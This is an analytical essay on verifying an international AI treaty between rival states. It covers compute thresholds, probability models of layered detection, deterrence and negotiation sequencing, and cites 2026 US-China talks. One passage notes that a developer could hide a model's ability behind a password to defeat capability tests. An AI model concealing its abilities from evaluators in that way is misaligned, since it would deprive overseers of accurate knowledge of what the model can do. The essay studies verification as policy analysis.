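Under this approach, a large company couldn't escape its duties by training just below a threshold, distilling its own model or improving it after approval. It would also know in advance that the rules applied. Regulators could examine how the company manages risk generally instead of waiting for a model to qualify, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank rather than just its largest loan.

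But a spending threshold misses capable small developers. At the chip speed and rental price used above, 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million. Staff, data and failed experiments add much more, but a company could still train a model above the EU's threshold while spending far less than, say, $1 billion a year. The spending threshold would miss more developers as compute needs fell. Developer-based rules also don't cover people who modify a published model or steal a private one.

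Between rival states, spending is even harder to verify than computing. A state can look for its rival's data centres and compare chip records with factory shipments, but the rival's ministry of defence won't publish its AI budget, and a company can spread its costs among subsidiaries and state laboratories. The two methods work better together. California's 2025 law reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Requiring both conditions spares small companies, but negotiators who were more worried about missing a dangerous model would apply a treaty's rules to any developer that met either one.

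### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models have repeatedly outperformed larger ones because of better data, post-training and design, and a count of training compute misses improvements made at run time. Scale also predicts specific abilities poorly. If governments use compute at all, she would prefer a threshold that is updated as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

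Heim and Koessler defend a more modest use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy but point out that a regulator can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is also cheap to measure, and a threshold based on it is fairly hard to evade and mostly affects developers who can afford to comply. They would use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler also consider the obvious alternatives harder to use, because data quality has no objective measure, architecture is difficult to quantify, and the number of parameters is harder to monitor than compute.

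Developments since 2024 mostly support Hooker's description of the problem. Even the lower estimates of algorithmic progress would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years, and running a model for longer has become a standard way to improve it. But her remedies would be hard to use in a treaty. Two rival states would keep arguing about the weights in a risk index, and a threshold defined relative to other models would always select the largest ones, even if a smaller model were more dangerous.

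Heim and Koessler's defence works reasonably well for a regulated threshold. If the threshold is too low, a harmless model is tested unnecessarily, and if it is too high, designation or a capability-based duty may still cover a dangerous model later. The defence gives much less support to a strict cap like MIRI's, where compute alone determines whether a training run is legal. The case for a cap rests on MIRI's separate argument that nobody can judge the models safely.

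## Whether layers add assurance or fail at the weakest one

If compute alone decides which models the testers examine, a model that slips past the compute threshold also escapes the tests. The testers might still catch it if they had another way to find it. The assurance a layered treaty gives therefore depends on how the layers connect, as well as on how good each one is.

### Independent checks and chains

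Suppose someone in state A secretly gives a model a forbidden ability. Say the compute layer has a 90% chance of detecting the project, the evaluation layer has an 80% chance of finding the ability, and the use layer has a 30% chance of exposing it when the model is misused. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

If all three checks look for the same violation independently, the violator has to get past every one of them. The chances of a miss multiply:

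0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014

The treaty then catches the violation with a probability of 0.986, which is better than its best single check.

Under a conditional permit, testers usually examine a model because its training run was large enough to declare. The large run is legal, so noticing it only brings the model to the testers, who still have to find the ability. Both steps have to succeed, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, lower than for either step alone. An independent use check catches some of the violations that get through:

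1 − 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.804

Now suppose the violator trains a smaller model with the same ability, which cuts the compute figure from 0.9 to 0.2.

| How the layers connect | Large run | Small run |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.986 | 0.888 |
| Tests only after a compute trigger | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| The same, plus an independent use check | 0.804 | 0.412 |
| Each layer acts only if the one before it did | 0.216 | 0.048 |

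When the compute check weakens, three independent checks lose only about ten percentage points, while a chain of the compute check and capability tests loses more than three quarters of its value. A chain of all three layers does worse than its weakest layer would alone.

Under a strict compute cap, inspectors can act on a large run without waiting for a capability test, but the cap doesn't help with small runs.

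Later layers can also recheck earlier ones. Harack and colleagues give the example of a treaty that bans certain training data. If inspectors miss the data, testers can look for abilities that the model could have learned only from that data. This provides a second chance to detect the violation, unless the developer has hidden the ability behind a password.

### When one cause defeats several checks

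*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows why combining safety techniques can look attractive. A single technique that fails one time in 100 leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion cases, if their failures are independent.

Failures often aren't independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial overlap in failures. Nogueira and others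 found that a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

American and Chinese testers could have the same trouble if they learned from the same papers and used similar AI systems to mark the answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If two states built an AI evaluator they both trusted, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, it should probably differ as much as possible from the models it tests.

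A treaty also has to deal with deliberate common-cause failure, in which one actor defeats several safeguards at once. A government that hides chips may also appoint the testers, direct the prosecutors and keep the records. Iraq's atomic energy commission had a similar conflict of roles.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that A's government has arranged to defeat all three checks. The three independent checks then catch the violation with a probability of

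0.7 × 0.986 = 0.69

Adding a fourth check under the same government's control, with a detection chance of 0.9, raises this only to 0.70. Moving the existing compute check out of the government's control, for example by relying on a foreign factory's shipping records, does much more. If the government defeats the other two checks, this one still works nine times in ten, and the total rises to

0.7 × 0.986 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.96

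Moving only the weak use check out of its control would give 0.78.

### The evader chooses the route

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping defences, based on the Swiss cheese model from engineering. Each layer has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. The report cautions that this approach focuses on preventing accidents and is unlikely to be enough by itself. A treaty also has to deal with states that deliberately look for the holes so they can cheat.

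Harack and colleagues ask how much a state should worry if a perfect verification system covers 80% of its rival's hardware, and they think the answer depends on the politics of the agreement. It also depends on what the rival knows. The system would catch 80% of violations if they happened on randomly chosen chips, but none if the rival knew which chips were outside the system and used only those.

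Baker and colleagues draw the general rule that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance on the weakest route, because a rational violator will take that route. For the chain with an independent use check, this means 0.412 rather than 0.804. Statistics about past violations could hide the weakness. If nine out of ten earlier violators had trained large models, the system would have caught about 76% of all earlier violators, but the next one could read the treaty and train a small model.

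Spending on the strongest layer then achieves very little. Raising the compute check on large runs from 0.9 to 0.99 leaves the small-run route at 0.412, while raising the use check from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts it to 0.58. Extra money for monitoring declared sites may not help much either if the search for hidden sites fails first, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect.

Baker and colleagues add that their rule leaves out the practical difficulties of a route and the possibility of combining small violations. Those difficulties can be substantial. Suppose, again with invented rates, that B's searches have a 20% monthly rate of finding a site with 10,000 H100s but only a 2% rate of finding one with 790. The large site needs about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP and the small one about a year. B would have an 18% chance of finding the large site in time and a 21% chance of finding the small one. Using a site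 that is ten times harder to spot would not help the violator, because it has to stay hidden for twelve times as long.

### False alarms and weak evidence

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose B monitors 300 developers in A, one of which has built a forbidden model, and each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of honest developers each year. If B investigates every developer that any check flags, it will have to investigate about 43 honest developers a year along with the guilty one. That is more than twice the 20 challenge inspections a year that MIRI's draft would allow.

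B could instead wait until at least two checks agree. This would reduce the number of honest developers under investigation to about two, but lower the chance of catching a large run from 0.986 to 0.798 and of catching a small run from 0.888 to 0.364.

B doesn't have to treat every alarm as a yes or a no, though. Before any check, the chance that a particular developer is the guilty one is 1 in 300. A compute alarm is 18 times as likely for a guilty developer as for an honest one (0.9 ÷ 0.05), an evaluation alarm 16 times and a use alarm 6 times. The odds multiply:

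| Alarms so far | Chance that the developer is guilty |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.3% |
| Compute | 6% |
| Compute and evaluation | 49% |
| Compute, evaluation and use | 85% |

This is good evidence for layered treaties. The use check misses most violations, but when it raises an alarm, it turns an even chance of a violation into a fairly strong case. The calculation again assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If one bad intelligence report set off all three alarms, the last two would add no evidence.

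Baker and colleagues write that at the intermediate stages, B could ask A to explain, concentrate its checks on one organisation, demand more intrusive access, or ask A to switch off some computers during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties, to stop a state from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. Because the early steps do little harm when a suspicion is wrong, B can act on evidence too weak to justify sanctions.

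### How much detection is enough to deter

Fear of being caught may deter a would-be violator. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how likely detection must be for that to happen. It models a leading country and a follower that have both agreed to pause frontier AI but could secretly continue.

In his example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a breakout that the other doesn't answer at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and the race begins. With a chance q of timely discovery, cheating is worth no more than restraint when

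1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) ≤ 2.5

This gives q ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

With these payoffs, a treaty that tests models only after a compute trigger wouldn't deter someone who keeps training runs small, because it detects only 16% of such violations. Adding the independent use check raises detection to 41%, which would be enough to deter them. A layer that is weak by itself could therefore make the difference between a treaty that deters violations and one that doesn't.

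Making evasion harder also helps. If the extra effort of hiding reduced the value of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 2.9, a 21% chance of discovery would be enough to deter one.

Discovery also has to come early enough for B to respond. Compute checks can produce evidence before or during training, but misuse is usually discovered after the model exists. If only a third of the use layer's discoveries came early enough, that layer's figure would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and the treaty's chance of catching a small run in time would be 24%, below Gan's 32%.

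Gan shows that this time limit gets shorter as a pause goes on, because both countries keep installing computers and a secret programme could reach the leader's frozen position sooner. In his example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. If monitoring stays the same, the chance of discovering the programme in time falls from 32% to 24% and then 17%.

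The countries could pay for more monitoring, but only up to what they gain from the agreement. In the example they reach that limit after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has shrunk to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last 31.8 months. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so on the same assumptions the agreement would fail from the start.

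The 32% detection rate that deters cheating falls far short of assurance, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, but the countries in Gan's example would pay for at most 1.7 times as much. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a similar standard in nuclear safeguards, a target of about 90% detection for significant diversions of material.

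Gan's percentages shouldn't guide a negotiation directly. He says no evidence supports the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and the inspectors in his model never raise a false alarm. The model also assumes that being overtaken is a serious loss even if temporary, but in the same simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. A threat to restart deters only if the other country believes it. The threat is believable in the example because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, but a government that feared the race more might prefer to wait.

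His distinction between deterring a violation and reliably detecting it is still useful. Deterrence may be enough for a violation that does limited harm. If a single success could be catastrophic, as MIRI believes, a 68% success rate for anyone who isn't deterred seems far too high.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In *Proving the Negative*, an August article in War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines a limited agreement in which the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs to avoid surprising each other.

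His argument starts from an old problem. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that the transparency needed to show compliance may also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit. Daley thinks AI turns this into a loop:

1. A fears that B will learn secrets from the monitoring data, so it provides less.
2. B becomes less certain that A is complying.
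3. B improves its analysis, but better analysis also extracts more secrets from the same data.
4. A now assumes the worst about any access, while B's domestic critics demand more of it.

Even summary reports could be revealing. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. A also has to worry about what B's future AI could infer from data B stores today.

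Suppose that, in the probability model, better sensors raise the compute figure from 0.9 to 0.95, but A responds by giving testers less access, which cuts the evaluation figure from 0.8 to 0.6. The chance that the chain catches a large run then drops from 0.72 to 0.57. Harack and colleagues make the related point that a combination of checks may reveal more of a state's secrets than any single check does. They expect privacy-preserving methods to reduce this problem.

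Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, which means that a monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He acknowledges that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody knows whether filterability can work against a determined state.

He also argues that politicians decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three nuclear inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither figure came from a technical calculation. Opponents of a test ban could also point to a real way of cheating, muffling an explosion inside a large underground cavity. They emphasised the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise present each possible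 evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

Daley's loop is plausible but has not been measured, and he doesn't claim it always prevails. It should be weaker for checks that reveal little, such as chip counts, than for tests of a secret model, which is a reason to get as much assurance as possible from the less revealing checks.

### The risk of false confidence

Critics can argue that a hybrid treaty has both the intrusiveness of compute inspections and the vagueness of rules about capability and use. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, goes further and calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest over AI as a competition for chips, factories, talent and energy.

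This seems right about AI models, which a state can copy and use for almost anything. It is less convincing about hardware, since inspectors can count chips and factories. A country that sees chips and factories as the basis of its power may refuse any limit on them, even though they can be counted.

Weak layers could also make governments careless. Suppose B's spies have a 0.5 chance of discovering a violation without any treaty. B then joins a treaty that it believes is 98.6% reliable, although on the route A would choose it is only 41.2% reliable. B moves its spies to other work, and their chance falls to 0.1. The combined chance is

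1 − 0.588 × 0.9 = 0.47

which is slightly worse than before the treaty.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Extra guards can reduce security if one fault defeats them all, if each guard leaves the work to the others, or if managers take more risks because they feel protected. Under an AI treaty, testers might search less thoroughly because they assume chip inspectors would have noticed anything serious.

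*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn suggested further side effects, including lower morale, and found some evidence of them at American nuclear plants. He concluded, however, that these arguments only give managers reason to think carefully about the number of guards, and don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

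Bunn's answer also applies to AI. In the example, the treaty leaves B worse off only because B misjudged it and cut back its own intelligence. If B had kept its intelligence at 0.5, the combined chance would have been 0.71. A treaty with weak layers can still help a government that knows how weak they are.

Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements operate without any oversight, and calls this a fragile political choice. An unverified rule on use would not be unusual, but an AI treaty should identify which of its rules nobody can verify.

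### Three rules for connecting the layers

**Give the testers more than one way to find a model.** A compute threshold should be only one of the triggers for testing. Others could be a whistleblower's report, a serious incident, a nomination by another state or a random draw. Suppose these together have a 0.5 chance of bringing the small model to the testers, independently of the compute check. The chance that the testers see it rises from 0.2 to

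1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The chance that the treaty catches the violation rises from 0.412 to 0.636, without any improvement in the tests themselves.

Layers add more assurance when they draw on separate sources of information. Ten reports from state A's national authority are little better than one. State B could check A's chip count against foreign factory records, have someone outside A's control run some of the tests, and look for victims of misuse in its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification methods and groups them by target, such as covert projects, declared high-risk organisations and declared chips. This grouping can help reveal gaps, since several methods aimed at declared chips can all miss a covert project.

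The sources must also have different weaknesses. Harack and colleagues calculate that someone with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both, if the checks are fully independent. Two kinds of sensor that run the same faulty software would not be fully independent.

A state should not be able to switch off the checks on itself. MIRI's draft breaks this rule by letting the United States and China veto inspections of their own sites. An exemption for military data centres has the same effect, and so does a law that lets a minister dismiss the testers before they report. If a state can block a check whenever it would find something, the check has zero chance of catching that state, however well it works when the state has nothing to hide.

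A treaty can make it visible when a government expels inspectors or cuts a cable, and can set the consequence in advance, but it can't physically prevent either. If a sensor stops reporting, for example, the government hosting it might have 24 hours to restore it or let inspectors in, after which the other parties could suspend chip sales without another vote. An honest operator with a broken sensor would lose little under this rule. A violator would have to either leave the sensor on or alert the other parties by turning it off.

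## Which layer to adopt first

States don't have to adopt every layer at once. Suppose two states agree on the general shape of a treaty but can negotiate only one layer this year. They could make a serious case for starting with compute limits, capability tests or rules on use.

### Starting with compute

TSMC alone still makes most advanced AI chips, so A and B could start a chip register from the company's records and those of its largest customers. Delay makes this harder because there will be more chips to trace. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a register opened in 2028 would start with twice as many chips to trace as one opened in 2027.

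The chip supply may also become less concentrated. AsiaOne quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it is building its own supply. He thinks China is "probably many years behind", though he has a reason to say so because he defends restrictions on those sales. When a Huawei chip replaces an Nvidia one, the Chinese government controls the factory record for that chip, which a foreign factory would otherwise hold.

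The main argument against starting here is that the two countries quarrel most about chips, and a register would show each where its rival's chips are. The MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues, includes an article on "Protective Actions" that lets a state sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort if it has credible evidence that someone is using them to develop superintelligence. A government deciding whether to declare its sites would see that the declaration also gives its rival a list of targets.

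### Starting with tests

The American and British institutes already test models together, and American and Chinese testers could start doing so without opening any data centres to inspection. Each team could download the same published model, run the same tasks and compare scores. If the model's true success rate were 30% and each team ran 100 trials, their scores would differ by less than about 13 percentage points 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that one team was better at eliciting the model's abilities, and the teams could work out why without showing each other a secret model.

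The US government has expressed interest in something like this. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Although Scher and colleagues distrust tests as a basis for permission, they also want the two countries to develop common standards for evaluating whether models help with biological and similar weapons.

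Sharing test methods reveals less than inspections do, but it also verifies less, since B would learn how A tests models but not which models A has. Some methods are also sensitive, because a good test of hacking ability contains real attacks, and better elicitation makes a model more useful to whoever has it.

### Starting with rules on use

Leaders can announce a pledge at a summit without passing a law or hiring an inspector. Supporters hope a first agreement will get officials used to dealing with each other, so that harder agreements can follow.

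Experience so far is not very encouraging. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 at which the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and raised export controls instead. In November 2024, the two countries still made the pledge on nuclear weapons mentioned earlier. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the pledge "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but the administration showed little interest until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

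Very little happened for about 18 months after the pledge, and then a frightening model seems to have revived the talks. This suggests that A and B shouldn't postpone other work in the hope that a pledge will make it easier, though one case with a change of government in the middle can't show that pledges never build momentum.

### What has to come before what

A state can't check whether another state's chips did the declared work until it knows which chips that state has. Testers can't grant or refuse permission until both states accept the same tests and the same failing score. Nobody can certify a state's regulator until that state has passed a law and the regulator has handled some cases.

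| Step | What it needs first | Lead time | Basis for the lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | An agreed threshold and an office to receive notices | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart, for a registry of training transcripts |
| Checks on what chips compute | A chip register | 1–3 years for sensors, about 5 years for a full system | Scher and Thiergart; Harack and colleagues |
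| Checks built into new chips | Designs that both sides trust, then replacement of old chips | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Permission by test | Agreed tests and proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years for the proof | Scher and Thiergart |
| Certification of regulators | Domestic law, a working authority and a record of cases | 2 years from law to enforcement | The EU's AI Act and its prohibited practices |

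The layers depend on each other less than this might suggest, so A and B could work on several at the same time. Suppose the compute limits require one year to set up a register and another three for the checks on chips. The capability tests take one year to agree on and four more for the proof of identity, and the rules on use take two years for domestic law and one for the first certification. The one-year figures are guesses. If each layer waited for the previous one, the whole treaty would take 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 years. If all three started together, it would take five.

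When work starts matters at least as much as the order in which duties take effect. Engineers should start immediately on the slowest parts, such as hardware that both sides trust, even if the first binding duty is only to announce large training runs.

### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues describe one route to their agreement. They call this route a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates.

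1. The American and Chinese leaders declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI and won't be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Both countries begin tracking chips, make limited declarations about them and fund research on verification.
2. Officials set up secure communication channels. Each country gives the other a confidential report every year on its most consequential AI systems, covering their purpose, abilities, hardware and the location of data centres, but not the parameters or algorithms. Each also gives advance notice of training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds.
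3. The two countries negotiate the ban on large training runs, the rules on chips and the restrictions on research. They also test methods of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other states join.
5. Governments use the time they have gained to work on making superintelligence safe, and on preventing misuse and concentrations of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence using the solutions it has found.

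The plan's first stage includes chip tracking and verification research as well as pledges on use. The pledges give leaders something to announce while the slower work begins. Tests play only a small part before the compute limits take effect, which fits MIRI's view that nobody can yet judge these systems safely.

The notices are the weakest part of the second stage. If A announces three training runs and carries out four, only B's own intelligence could reveal the fourth in that stage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests having the company that supplies the computing confirm the notices, which would help when a developer rents its chips. But a company or army with its own data centre would be confirming its own notice. The board also warns that developers can get round some checks by renting capacity in another country.

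The board also describes a sequence, but its steps mainly improve the evidence of compliance and leave the obligations much the same. Checks built into chips would take a few years to reach enough of the world's computing, so states would begin with self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails. They could then add power meters and network monitors to existing chips. A later generation of chips might prove, or even enforce, almost any property of a computation without revealing anything else. The board adds that reporting could grow into a licensing system, in which only certified developers from participating countries can use large amounts of computing.

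The two sequences fit together fairly well. MIRI's second stage needs only self-reports and supplier confirmation, while its fourth would be reckless without something close to the board's later methods. MIRI would initially make up for missing technology by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

Scher and colleagues themselves warn, however, that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more chips will spread and supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen. A slow sequence that begins with several years of confidence-building could therefore leave the two countries trusting each other more but less able to check compliance.

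### Rules that start at a warning sign

A and B could also sign the strict rules now but activate them only when an agreed event occurs. The event might be a model that can do months of AI research without supervision, or an AI-driven attack that shuts down a power grid. OpenAI's framework and the conditional treaty use similar triggers for individual models, but this event would activate a whole layer of A and B's treaty.

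A commitment that takes effect only if a warning sign appears helps when governments disagree about the danger. Governments that think the sign will never appear give up little by signing, so those that expect it soon can get the commitment in advance.

The two states would still have to agree that the sign had appeared, and if either could veto that finding, the rules might never start. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed a similar problem by making the return of UN sanctions automatic. They would return 30 days after a participant complained of serious non-performance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China rejected the result as legally invalid, which shows that an automatic trigger can get past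 a veto but can't make a powerful state accept the outcome.

Lead times are another difficulty. Suppose the stricter layer needs sensors that take 18 months to make and install. If the training compute of the largest models keeps growing about fivefold a year, it will be about 11 times as high (5^1.5) by the time the sensors work. The parties would have to either set the trigger far below the level that worries people, or install the equipment beforehand and leave only the limit inactive until the trigger is reached. The second option seems much safer, although a government that doubts the danger will question paying for equipment it never expects to use.

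A trigger based on tests would discourage developers from testing, as would a duty to report results. Some triggers would reduce this problem, such as a test by the other country's institute or a serious incident that a company can't hide.

### How chemical weapons rules and aviation audits were phased in

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. Under its terms, it would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. In the interval, a preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors, bought equipment and wrote procedures, while states drafted laws and set up national authorities.

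The Chemical Weapons Convention received its 65th ratification in October 1996, which fixed the date it would take effect. Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified it yet, although they owned most of the world's chemical weapons. The date put pressure on the US Senate, because a country outside the convention would have no seat on its council and would eventually face restrictions on its chemical trade. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it that November.

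An AI treaty could copy the preparatory commission almost unchanged. The ratification rule is less suitable, because a limit on frontier training would achieve little if the 65 states that brought it into force had no advanced AI. Four years is also a long wait. Compute needs would fall in that time, so a threshold written into the signed text would be far too high when it took effect. The drafters would do better to sign a procedure for setting the threshold and choose the number at the end of the wait.

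Aviation moved from voluntary to compulsory checks in a few years. In the mid-1990s ICAO began to assess how well governments supervised their airlines, but only at a government's request, and it kept the findings confidential. In 1998 its assembly voted to make regular audits compulsory for every member, and the audits began in January 1999.

During the voluntary period, ICAO trained assessors and tested its method, but a government with a weak regulator had little reason to ask for an assessment. Outside pressure probably helped make the audits mandatory. The American FAA had been rating foreign regulators since 1992, so other governments had a reason to prefer a common audit to an American one. Voluntary exchanges between AI institutes might develop in the same way, but perhaps only if regulators in a large market start to impose their own ratings.

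### What the talks of 2026 produced

China's commerce ministry said in September that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was presumably the first in this format, since the two countries had already held talks on AI in 2024. At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about it. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which quotes Reuters, puts the next round in November. In early November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

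When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached the understanding on military AI described earlier. The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what they would contain, how they would apply or when negotiations would start. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

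This covers part of the first of MIRI's stages and the beginning of the second. The countries have an understanding about one use of AI and are building an incident channel. None of these accounts mentions declarations of chips, advance notice of training runs or annual reports, and Bessent's remark about testing is only an expectation. The channel is still worth having because it could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it works only after something has gone wrong.

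Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, an Associated Press report, describes a voluntary promise by the companies that has no legal force and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Two weeks earlier Trump had written that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, so even a voluntary accord was a change of tone.

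The accord could help a treaty that starts with capability tests, since it may produce auditors who know the companies well. But a state can't certify a company's promise in place of a law. The accord places no duty on the US government that China could cite if a company dismissed its auditor, and no Chinese company has signed it.

### Bargaining over a lead

A simple model helps to show why the harder stages may fail. Let the benefits of advanced AI be worth 1 in total, which the two countries somehow divide. If they race, the country that is behind wins everything with probability p, but there is a chance c that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The follower will accept an agreement only if its share is at least

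p × (1 − c)

and the leader will offer at most

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − c)

The difference between these two amounts is exactly c, so the range of possible deals is as wide as the danger that both sides see in a race. With p = 0.4 and c = 0.1, the follower needs 0.36 and the leader can offer up to 0.46. The follower would reject a freeze that left it with 0.2, even though both countries would gain from a fairer one.

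Optimism can remove the room altogether. If the follower thinks its chance of winning is 0.5 and the leader thinks it is only 0.3, the follower demands 0.45 and the leader offers at most 0.37. They could agree only if both put the risk of catastrophe at about 17% or more. (James Fearon used similar reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* in 1995 to explain why countries fight when a settlement would suit both better.)

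The Brussels Times' opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that Chinese models are catching up and that China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. On that view, China would be accepting a ceiling just as its advantages began to matter. The article also notes that Amodei's September call to pace the frontier came with demands for tighter export controls and for a democratic lead "as large as possible". Beijing took this as an attempt to hold China back. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". Chinese experts cited in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't were trying to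 contain China.

How unfair a freeze is depends on what it freezes. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP. The leader has already reached the cap, and the follower's largest run is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the follower's runs grow fivefold a year, it reaches the cap in a year and the lead in training compute disappears. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would instead preserve the gap. China should find the cap on training runs much easier to accept, and the United States may object to it for the same reason.

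Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That is a small lead to give up if superintelligence (SI) might kill everyone, but it looks much larger to a president who believes that "whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Trump as saying.

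The same small lead makes inspection risky for the leading country. If inspectors learned enough about its methods to save the follower two months of work, a six-month lead would shrink by a third. The leader would learn less of value from the follower's laboratories. The follower may also refuse inspections, as the Soviet Union often did early in the Cold War, partly because secrecy hid how weak it was. These problems favour starting with checks that reveal little, such as the joint tests of published models.

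In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the premise that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, mainly through the chip trade, to encourage a mutual agreement.

In the model above, throttling lowers the follower's chance of winning. If p falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the follower will settle for 0.27 instead of 0.36. But the most the leader will offer also falls, from 0.46 to 0.37, so the room for a deal remains 0.1. Pressure therefore changes who gets what without making agreement more likely, unless it also persuades an overconfident follower that it can't win. It might make agreement less likely if the follower decides that the leader will use any agreement to put more pressure on it.

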